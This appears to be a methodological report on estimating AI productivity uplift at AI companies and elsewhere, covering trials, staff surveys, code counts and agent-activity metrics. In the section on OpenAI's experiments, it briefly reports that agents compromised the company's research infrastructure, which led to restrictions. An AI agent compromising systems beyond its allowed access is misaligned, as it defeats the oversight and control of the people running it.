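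Shorter, more intensive trials should reduce refusals and unfinished tasks, because people may agree to a week without AI when they would refuse several months, especially for higher pay. But developers could still save their most AI-friendly tasks for the week after the trial, unless the researchers include everything the developers work on. A week is also too short to show whether AI helps with a long project.

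**Fixed tasks.** Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back the tasks that suit AI best. People can still refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI, so METR gave AI to all participants in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

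This 1.8x is one model's advantage over another, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Multiplying it by an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 would work only if that estimate came from similar tasks. A script's running time is also unusually easy to measure, and the participants didn't have to decide whether the script was worth speeding up.

Chan and colleagues propose a broader comparison of how people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI perform on set research tasks. They consider this only moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and the researchers must specify in advance how people and AI will work together. The results would also depend on the choice of tasks, since AI alone is likely to do relatively well on clearly defined work that divides into parallel parts, while people working with AI are likely to do relatively well on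 long, vague problems.

Researchers could randomize by developer, so that each person works either with or without AI throughout. They could then count everything that person finishes, and overlapping tasks would no longer be a problem, but even fewer people would volunteer.

Employers can assign access to AI without asking for volunteers, but they may find it hard to keep the comparison group from using it. Microsoft's Copilot trial, which began in September 2022, ended early for this reason. Cui and colleagues report that developers in the comparison group heard about AI coding tools and sought access, and Microsoft let them use Copilot from April 2023.

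People in a comparison group may also use AI secretly. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The interviewees suggested monitoring participants, restricting their laptops, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people could admit to using AI and researchers could exclude their data.

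All these designs are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out during a single trial of AI assistance in biology. It proposes detailed trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests for the models released in between. If participants can switch to each new model as it appears, the trial can still validly compare working with AI to working without it, but the result describes a mixture of models over several months.

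### What a trial of an organization would need

The standard analysis of a randomized trial assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's results. Colleagues constantly violate this assumption because they review each other's code, use each other's tools and share ideas. Statisticians call this *interference*, and it can make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is. For example, when researchers share a computing cluster, those with AI can take computing time from the others, which exaggerates the difference between them.

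Interference can also make the measured gain too small. Suppose two colleagues each complete ten pieces of work a week without AI. One of them then uses AI to build a tool that helps them both, and now completes fifteen a week while the other completes thirteen. Comparing the two suggests an uplift of 1.15x, although their combined output has risen by 40%. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if both had AI, which is what a company would want to know.

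Randomizing whole teams keeps most of the effects that people have on each other's work within one group. Microsoft randomized 1,130 of the 1,746 developers in its trial by team, with an average of 6.2 members per team, and the rest individually. Teams can still affect each other if they share code or computing power, so a trial at an AI company would need to give each team a fixed computing budget. It would also need to measure how much useful research each team did, ideally as judged by people who don't know which teams had AI.

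Randomizing by team also makes a trial less precise. Members of a team share a manager, a project and deadlines, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and each extra member adds less information than an unrelated person would. Statisticians express the loss as the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people in each team, and r is the correlation between the results of two members of the same team. If r is 0, teammates' results are no more alike than those of people in different teams, so no information is lost. If r is 1, everyone in a team has the same result, so a team of ten provides only as much information as one person.

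A trial with 20 teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so its 200 people provide as much information as about 54 independent people (200 / 3.7). The confidence interval is almost twice as wide as it would be for 200 independent people. Doubling team size to 20 would add 200 people but raise the equivalent number only from 54 to 60, and no team size could raise it above 67. The company would need more teams instead, and it may not have many that do comparable research.

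A trial of this size could still be useful if AI's effect is large. If half the teams have AI and individual output has a standard deviation of half the average, the 95% interval would extend nearly 30 percentage points on either side of the estimate. That would probably be too imprecise to detect a 20% increase, but it would easily reveal a doubling of output.

Cost is another obstacle. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) calls the logistical cost of randomizing teams or offices "extraordinary" and proposes testing AI rollouts on simulated employees first. Simulations might help a company choose which rollout to try, but Paskov and colleagues caution that AI agents may behave differently from the people they stand in for. Simulating how researchers respond to AI also requires assuming much of what a trial would measure.

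### Delaying or withdrawing access

A company can make a trial easier to run by using delays that would happen anyway. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called gradual product rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If the company randomly chooses which teams get the tool first, the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, and nobody has to give up a tool they already have.

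The electronics manufacturer that Cui and colleagues studied gave some teams access to Copilot six weeks before others. That short gap helps explain why the estimate for that company was so imprecise, even with 3,054 developers.

An AI company could do the same with each new model before its public release to measure how much the model adds over the previous one. A few weeks may be long enough to see changes in code output but too short to see whether research improves. A longer delay would hold back the teams that are waiting for the model.

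Taking AI away from people who already use it gives a more direct comparison with working without AI. In 2023, a ban did this across Italy by making ChatGPT unavailable for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study 88,022 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal. It compared the change in Italian developers' activity with the change in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT remained available. Because everyone in Italy lost access at once, the result doesn't depend on who chose to adopt ChatGPT or when.

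Bonabi and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4%, counting new repositories, saved code changes and pull requests. They used data from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. An earlier comparison of just the four days before and after the ban had found no significant overall change, but they argue that such a short window misses effects that take longer to appear.

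The 6.4% is an average over all the Italian developers in the data, including any who had never used ChatGPT, so the loss for regular users was probably larger. Some people could have evaded the ban or switched to another chatbot, though the researchers' checks suggest this made little difference. The study also covers only a 2023 chatbot and public code, so its result can't be applied to companies that now run thousands of agents.

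Withdrawing AI from such a company could also overstate uplift, because its staff may be out of practice at working without it. In a short trial, people might postpone work until they had their agents back, which would exaggerate the loss.

The more useful AI is, the more output a company loses by withholding it from some staff for a trial. If AI doubles output, taking it away from half the staff for a month loses the company a quarter of that month's output. Delaying a new model for some teams loses less, because those teams give up only its advantage over the old one.

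No AI developer appears to have published a trial that randomly gave, delayed or removed its frontier research teams' access to AI. Microsoft's trial randomized teams, but the developers in it were building a wide range of software, and the tool was an early version of Copilot.

METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic in 2026 did not provide the missing trial evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the investigation's evidence as model performance data, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so Anthropic may have run trials that it has not made public.

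## Staff surveys and what their answers mean

A company that won't withhold AI from half its staff can still ask its researchers how much AI helps them. A survey takes days rather than months, costs little, and can cover models that only the company's own staff have used. But a survey has no comparison group working without AI, so each respondent has to imagine working without it, decide what counts as output, and put a number on the difference.

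### From a question to "4x"

Anthropic has polled its staff several times. In 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, whom it reached through internal channels and by contacting people directly. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, included the question "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Staff chose from options such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", and also chose one to describe the effect 12 months earlier.

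Staff who said they got "more done" could have meant more tasks or more valuable ones. The difference mattered at Anthropic, which found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code were minor fixes of a kind that staff said would usually be low priority.

Smaller polls appeared in system cards, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the card for Claude Opus 4.6. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents in each. For Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, or 2x, and the mean was 152%, or about 2.5x. In a group this small, one person can change the mean substantially. Removing one answer of 700% would lower it to about 115%.

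The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The April system card reported a geometric mean of about 4x "relative to zero AI assistance", with a wide spread of answers. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so 2x and 8x give 4x, where the ordinary mean would be 5x. It suits answers that tend to be off by a multiple, as when people are as likely to double the true figure as to halve it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that the median was also around 4x, so a few enormous answers can't account for the result.

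It is less clear what the 130 people were estimating. In the system card, Anthropic referred to productivity uplift "on individual tasks". In the later article, it described the estimate as output with Mythos Preview compared with output without any AI, on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

Taken literally, the second description is close to uplift on old tasks, which would make 4x a lower bound on value uplift. But METR suspects that many staff instead thought about how long last week's work would have taken by hand, which would make 4x an upper bound.

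Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x. It acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about exactly what the question meant. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

In a separate survey about Mythos Preview, one of the 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that asking participants to clarify their answers would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model, but it did not ask them this time.

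Anthropic has since published less of this kind of evidence. It ran no new survey for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 5 system card that it keeps internal productivity estimates but publishes only a limited amount of them, for competitive reasons.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR designed its own survey to separate speed from value. Between February and April 2026 it collected usable answers from 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for seven months.

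One question covered speed, meaning how much longer tasks would take without AI. Three covered value, which METR defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Two of these were the questions about how many copies of themselves a team would need and how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work. The third was about the fraction of their work's value they would have produced in the same time. METR intended it to match the question about months, since someone who would have needed two months for last month's work would have produced about half its value in one.

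| Measure | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, early 2026 | 3x |
| Value, early 2026 (three questions) | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value, recalled for March 2025 | 1.3x |
| Value, forecast for March 2027 | 2.5x |

The recalled and forecast figures come from one of the value questions, for which the median in March 2026 was 2x.

The speed answer exceeds the value answers, as METR expected. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because even a little low-value work can inflate a speed estimate. In its example, an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it, so the academic could truthfully report a 3.9x speedup when the only gain was a small website.

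METR also found a meaningful discrepancy between the months and fraction questions about value, which should have given about the same uplift. So wording can matter a great deal even when value is defined in advance. A median of 1.4x means AI adds 40% to the value of people's work, and 2x means it adds 100%.

METR also checked individual answers for contradictions. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers raised many warning signs. Only about a third of respondents raised none. The most common problem was that people divided their working time in a logically impossible way. Most of the main results hardly depend on how strict the filter is, but the 3x figure for speed does.

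Seven people gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the three value questions, and METR looked at these cases in detail. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain, or at least that no enormously more valuable work was visible from outside. Two others described abilities of AI agents that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. These seven were the most extreme respondents, so their errors don't show how far off the typical answer is.

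As a check that didn't rely on people estimating their own output, METR asked them what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. Without AI, someone with a value uplift of 1.4x would lose 29% of their work's value, and someone with 2x would lose half, so the answers are at least in the right range.

METR considers this weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay. Also, the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra output, so the employee has no strong reason to pay in proportion to it.

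### Why the answers can be wrong

The hardest part of answering a survey about AI speedup is imagining how the work would have gone without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who had just worked both with and without AI believed it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Survey respondents are usually in a worse position, because they may not have done a comparable task by hand for months. The 1.3x that METR's respondents recalled for March 2025 is close to what developers in that trial believed at the time. They were different people, so the similarity doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, but it gives little reason to trust their memories.

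A new model may make the problem worse for a while. People notice the tasks that used to fill their day and now take minutes, but it can take them longer to notice which steps now hold them up. During the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff credited it with major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

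Task substitution can distort an answer even when the respondent remembers everything correctly. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge told Anthropic that a human would have needed four years. Counting this as four years of output in a month gives a 48x speedup. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

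About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although METR's own staff and their contacts responded far more often. METR paid roughly 70% of participants, on average $200 each. Those who didn't take part may use AI less, or may have been less interested in a long questionnaire about it. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains in value, so if heavy users were also more likely to reply, the medians are too high for technical workers in general. A company can largely avoid this problem by getting most of its staff to answer.

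**Employers' expectations** may also affect answers. People who build an AI model have reasons to believe it is useful, and may feel that their colleagues expect them to say so. METR's staff may feel the opposite pressure, because METR is known for finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey.

METR lists several possible reasons why its own staff gave lower estimates than the other groups. They may have corrected their estimates towards the truth because they knew about the earlier findings, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that suits AI less, or have fewer chances to move to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR weakly favors the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' answers are too high. The survey can't show which explanation is right or how much an employer's expectations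 affect the answers. An anonymous survey run by outsiders might reduce the pressure to please a manager, but not the effect of a belief that everyone at the company shares.

### What a true 4x would imply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took the 4x figure literally, as researcher uplift, and estimated that it would make Anthropic's overall pace 1.75x as fast. That is not far below the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration.

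His median forecast for when AI will automate coding would also move from four years away to 1.3 years away, mainly because such a large uplift would mean current models were already much closer to full automation than he had thought.

Anthropic interpreted the result far less dramatically. It estimated in the system card that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, or around 40x. Greenblatt thinks about 5x would be enough. He infers that Anthropic either has a very different, unpublished view of how productivity turns into progress, or doesn't think its poll measured productivity in his sense.

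The 4x figure could still be literally true, because a 1.75x pace is below 2x and therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled its progress. But unless Greenblatt's conversion from productivity to progress is badly off, a literal 4x would put Anthropic closer to a doubling than it says it is.

Greenblatt's own guess was 1.55x for April 2026, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and on using AI models himself. He believes well-informed employees who have thought about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He converts 1.55x to an overall pace of about 1.2x. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar guess in a podcast interview released in February, saying that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%.

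These are also opinions, but from people who had a more specific quantity in mind. Kwa started from Anthropic's code output instead and estimated a researcher uplift of about 2.5x for the second quarter of 2026. He also discounts the 4x self-report, but his estimate is much higher than Greenblatt's.

### Does a constant bias leave the trend intact?

Even if the answers are too high, their growth over time might still be informative. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, relies on this idea. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the uplift reported in surveys to help predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

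Their simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds, so an increase from 1.1x to 1.2x counts as a doubling. They report that uplift in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings at roughly two months each. They lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's capabilities index.

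Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate uplift, but argue that this matters little for the growth rate unless the bias has increased significantly. Whether they are right depends on the form of the bias. The table applies several possible forms to the reported rise from 1.25x to 4x, before any adjustment for the trend in capabilities.

| Assumption | True uplift at the start | True uplift seven months later | Doubling time of the true gain |
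|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Reported gain is always 5.5 times the true gain | 1.05x | 1.55x | 2.0 months |
| Reported uplift is always 1.2 times the true uplift | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| Staff always report uplift on new tasks instead of value uplift | 1.22x | 2.65x | 2.4 months |
| Staff are accurate at first and inflate their answers later | 1.25x | 1.55x | 6.2 months |

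The argument works exactly when people exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time. If U is the true uplift and R is the reported uplift, the reported gain is R − 1 = k(U − 1), and dividing the later gain by the earlier one cancels k. If people instead multiply the whole uplift figure by a constant, the true gain grows faster than the reported one, because most of the small gain reported at the start was exaggeration.

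The figures for new tasks come from METR's example of an engineer who divides the day between documents and code changes that matter equally. If AI makes code changes g times as fast, the engineer's current work would take (1 + g)/2 times as long without AI, but value uplift is only √g. A reported 1.25x therefore corresponds to g = 1.5 and a value uplift of about 1.22x, while a reported 4x corresponds to g = 7 and a value uplift of about 2.65x. The doubling time rises only from 2.0 to 2.4 months, so in this example task substitution distorts the estimated level much more than the trend.

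The result changes much more if people change how they answer. Suppose Greenblatt's 1.55x is right for the end of the period. If the earlier 1.25x was exaggerated in the same proportion, the true gain still doubled every two months. If the 1.25x was accurate, the true gain doubled about every six months. We can't tell from the surveys alone which is right.

The bias may not have stayed constant, because the polls for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents and the March poll had 130, so different people were answering. The result also depends heavily on the early figure. If it had been 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the gain would have risen sixfold instead of twelvefold. Lifland and colleagues treat the answers as estimates of coding uplift, while Anthropic describes the March poll as covering output on people's projects, which can include much besides code.

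METR's early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured uplift in the same people. The participants' perceived gain was about 0.25, and their actual gain was about −0.16. No positive value of k converts the perceived gain into the actual one, and a negative gain has no doubling time.

Asking the same people the same question about different dates avoids some of these problems. METR's respondents put value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which gives a doubling time of about seven months for the gain above 1x. Their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies a much longer doubling time of around 20 months. Most of these respondents work outside the leading AI companies, though, and they gave the March 2025 figure from memory. Greenblatt guessed that uplift at AI companies was about 1.3x with Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and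 1.55x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. That implies a doubling time of about five months.

Kokotajlo also uses a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt have the impression that growth is slower than the surveys suggest. He puts coding uplift in August 2026 at 2x and expects an Automated Coder at 20x. Getting there takes a little over four doublings, which at five months each means May 2028. It would take less than nine months with a doubling time of two months, and about two and a half years with seven. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, which can't be estimated reliably from Anthropic's polls and which Kokotajlo chose largely by judgment.

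### Asking better questions

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls on Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if it considers the survey low-effort. He also wants Anthropic's leaders to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity. Ideally, an outside group would run the interviews the same way at every AI company.

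METR first recommends defining the central question carefully and asking how much more valuable people's work is, rather than how much faster they do it. Value is harder to think about, and many participants in METR's own survey complained of fatigue, so METR would make the next one shorter. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. By March 2027, for example, it could compare people's forecast of 2.5x with what they then report, although agreement would show only that their beliefs were consistent.

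The question about giving up AI tools could be more informative if the choice were real. METR suggests taking away some respondents' access for a month, with some probability, so that people have a reason to think about their answers. It also suggests asking employers how much they would need in return for losing the tools, since employers receive most of the benefit.

Greenblatt and METR differ somewhat on whom to ask. Greenblatt cares less about a representative sample than about finding employees who understand the different notions of uplift and take an interest in forecasting AI. That should reduce confusion about the question, but people who have thought a lot about AI progress may share mistaken assumptions. METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity at the company, how much more valuable employees' work has become. These people are closer to decisions about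 whether AI tools are worth their cost, and METR thinks they might give more grounded and less biased answers than individual researchers. They would still have to imagine how the same teams would have done without AI.

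## Counting code, experiments and agent work

Companies also keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory or imagination. Version-control systems store every change to the code, computing clusters log every experiment, and coding tools log every session with an agent. Counting these records takes little effort, can cover the whole staff, and lets a company compare this month with any earlier one. But the counts measure activity, which can grow for many reasons besides faster research.

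### Code at Anthropic

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging adds a change to the company's shared code, so abandoned drafts don't count. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. This timing is good evidence that AI caused much of the increase.

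Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged to production as of May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's system for crediting lines to Claude misses some that it wrote, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary software generated automatically.

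Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much faster anyone works. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an agent starts adding 400 lines of tests that she would never have written. The agent's share is now 80%, but she still writes 100 lines by hand. Anthropic's numbers don't rule out something similar. If output is eight times its old level and a fifth of it isn't credited to Claude, that fifth is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total.

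Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad their code. But code can also get longer unintentionally. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of software projects that adopted coding agents, found that the density of duplicated lines rose by 31.4% in the projects that used agents most heavily. Duplication adds lines without adding functions, and developers may have to make a later fix in several places.

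The figure also depends on whom the company counts. Anthropic's text refers to engineers, while its chart shows code per person. Suppose a company's 100 engineers go from merging 100 lines a day each to 800, and 100 managers and researchers who had never merged code start merging 80 lines a day each. Output per engineer has risen eightfold, but output per person who merges code has risen only 4.4-fold because the managers and researchers lower the average. If the company divides everyone's code by the number of engineers, it gets an 8.8-fold increase. Hiring can also lower the average, since new employees may merge little code for months.

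### Sessions judged by another Claude

Anthropic tries to measure the quality of Claude Code's work by having a separate Claude model read session records. This model counts a session as successful if Claude Code clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

This comes closer to measuring useful output than a line count does, but a judge from the same family of models may share the agent's blind spots. If Claude draws a wrong conclusion from an experiment, a Claude judge may accept it. The definition also relies on users to notice mistakes. Users who trust the agent and check less will make fewer corrections, which could raise the success rate even if the work is no better. Anthropic adds that changes in what people use Claude for can move the rate in the short term.

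The choice of sessions can reverse a result, as another of Anthropic's analyses shows. The company found 129 moments where a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session had turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier, the figure was 51%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had taken a strong next step, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that they generally choose better than researchers.

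### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday comes from adding up how long agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked. OpenAI's report counts anyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

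Agent time is an input to research, like electricity, and the amount of work done in an agent-hour varies enormously, so adding the two figures does not show that each person now does the work of 4.1 people. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend a night on an approach that fails. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix, agent time quadruples but she still has one fix. If a better model then finds the bug in a quarter of the time, agent time falls even though research has sped up.

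Spending on agents has the same weakness. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These amounts are what an outside customer would pay, not OpenAI's own costs. The researcher at the 90th percentile spends about 12 times as much as the median one, but that doesn't mean they get 12 times as much done. Spending also rises when people choose a more expensive model and falls when prices drop.

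A count of experiments measures research more directly, although growth in computing power may explain some of OpenAI's record count in August 2026. Experiments also differ in purpose and value, and a simple count would give the same weight to a security test, a run on an older model and a run on the newest model. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restricted the systems it used for training. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its new Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. In the week after further restrictions on Astra on August 7, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the decline.

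OpenAI also reports signs that researchers take up less of each other's time. Posts to one of its main internal channels for technical help have become less frequent, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them to work on improving other systems. A trial that times individual tasks would miss this saving. But better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, and the channel's traffic doesn't show whether the agents' answers were right.

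OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. This suggests that agents were taking on more of the research process, but the amount of text may not reflect the importance of the work, since an important decision may take only a sentence.

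Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses an AI system to judge whether agents succeed. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may favor work that is easy to check. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to intervene, while at Anthropic a session in which the user had to correct the agent would not count as a success. People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

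### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. Three AI models read a description of each merged pull request and a sample of the changed code, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

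| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days judged to hold at least 12 hours of unassisted work | Days judged to hold at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The data run from mid-April 2025 to mid-June 2026. The 2.0% for the first quarter amounts to only two days of work, so the comparison with a year earlier is unreliable. The rise since the end of 2025 is based on many more days, but they all come from the same 41 people. Epoch AI calculated its confidence intervals as if each day were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

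If the estimates are right, AI must have helped on the days in the last column, because no one can do 24 hours of unassisted work in an ordinary working day. The hours are only an upper bound on the time saved, since the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI.

The estimates could also be wrong. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, which is enough to move a 12-hour day into the last column. METR found that similar estimates were within a factor of two or three of human ones, but its judges read full records of the agents' work, so that check doesn't apply to Epoch AI's method. A constant error would affect the trend less than the level. But the trend would be distorted if AI-written code grew longer over time and the judges mistook length for difficulty, although Epoch AI instructed them not to.

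The figures also describe unusual days, since about 75% of the days in the latest quarter had less than 12 hours of estimated work. The contributors were software engineers building a product, and their days may be quite different from those of people running experiments.

### Ordinary companies

Codex's engineers build an AI coding tool and probably use it well. Most software companies have seen much smaller changes. Noda's *AI and engineering velocity* covers more than 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026. AI use rose by an average of 65%, and median pull-request throughput rose by 7.76%. Noda, who runs DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, concludes that most organizations are gaining 5% to 15%.

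This compares companies with their own past. Many of their developers probably already used AI in 2024, so the result is the change that came with more or better AI, not the difference between AI and no AI. Throughput could also have changed for other reasons, such as layoffs or teams dividing their work differently.

Researchers can remove some of these other influences by comparing companies that adopt tools at different times. Suppose company A adopts an agent in March, and its weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 by August. Company B doesn't adopt it until September, and its pull requests rise from 200 to 220 over the same months. A grew by 30% and B by 10%, so the estimated effect of the agent is the difference, 20 percentage points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. In a staggered design, researchers also make a second estimate after B adopts the agent, by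 comparing B's change with that of companies that still haven't adopted it.

The method assumes that A would have grown at the same rate as B without the agent. It fails if companies adopt agents just as they start a big project. The way a study dates adoption can introduce the same problem. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), for example, dates adoption in open-source projects to the first month with a pull request from an agent. A project is more likely to receive its first agent pull request in a busy month, and the burst of activity could look like an effect of the agent.

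The results vary a lot. A 2025 study by Sarkar at the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39% more pull requests when Cursor's agent became their default. According to LeadDev, the study compared 24 organizations that used Cursor with 8 similar ones that didn't, and found no significant short-run rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. With only eight comparison organizations, one or two unusual ones could shift the estimate considerably. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) used a staggered design to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and found an early gain in code output that faded within a few months.

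Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and a similar agent, GitHub Copilot CLI. They compared engineers who used either agent in the second week of January 2026 with a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of non-adopters whose output had tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months. The control served as a forecast of what the adopters would have done without the agents. By the end of April, the adopters had merged 24% more pull requests than forecast, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

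The gain did not clearly fade over the four months. To test their method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1%, close to the zero that a sound method should give. This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but something else could still have changed for them in January. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. The engineers had been using earlier versions of Copilot for years, so the 24% is the gain from agents on top of existing AI tools.

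They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without it, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This comparison controls for differences between engineers, but not for differences between weeks. A week full of meetings leaves little time either to use an agent or to merge code, so the two would be correlated even if the agent had no effect. Similarly, engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks when they used agents most, which is why the researchers call the result an association.

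### From lines of code to finished software

What you count can matter more than which method you use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| Measure of output | Level relative to no AI tools |
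|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
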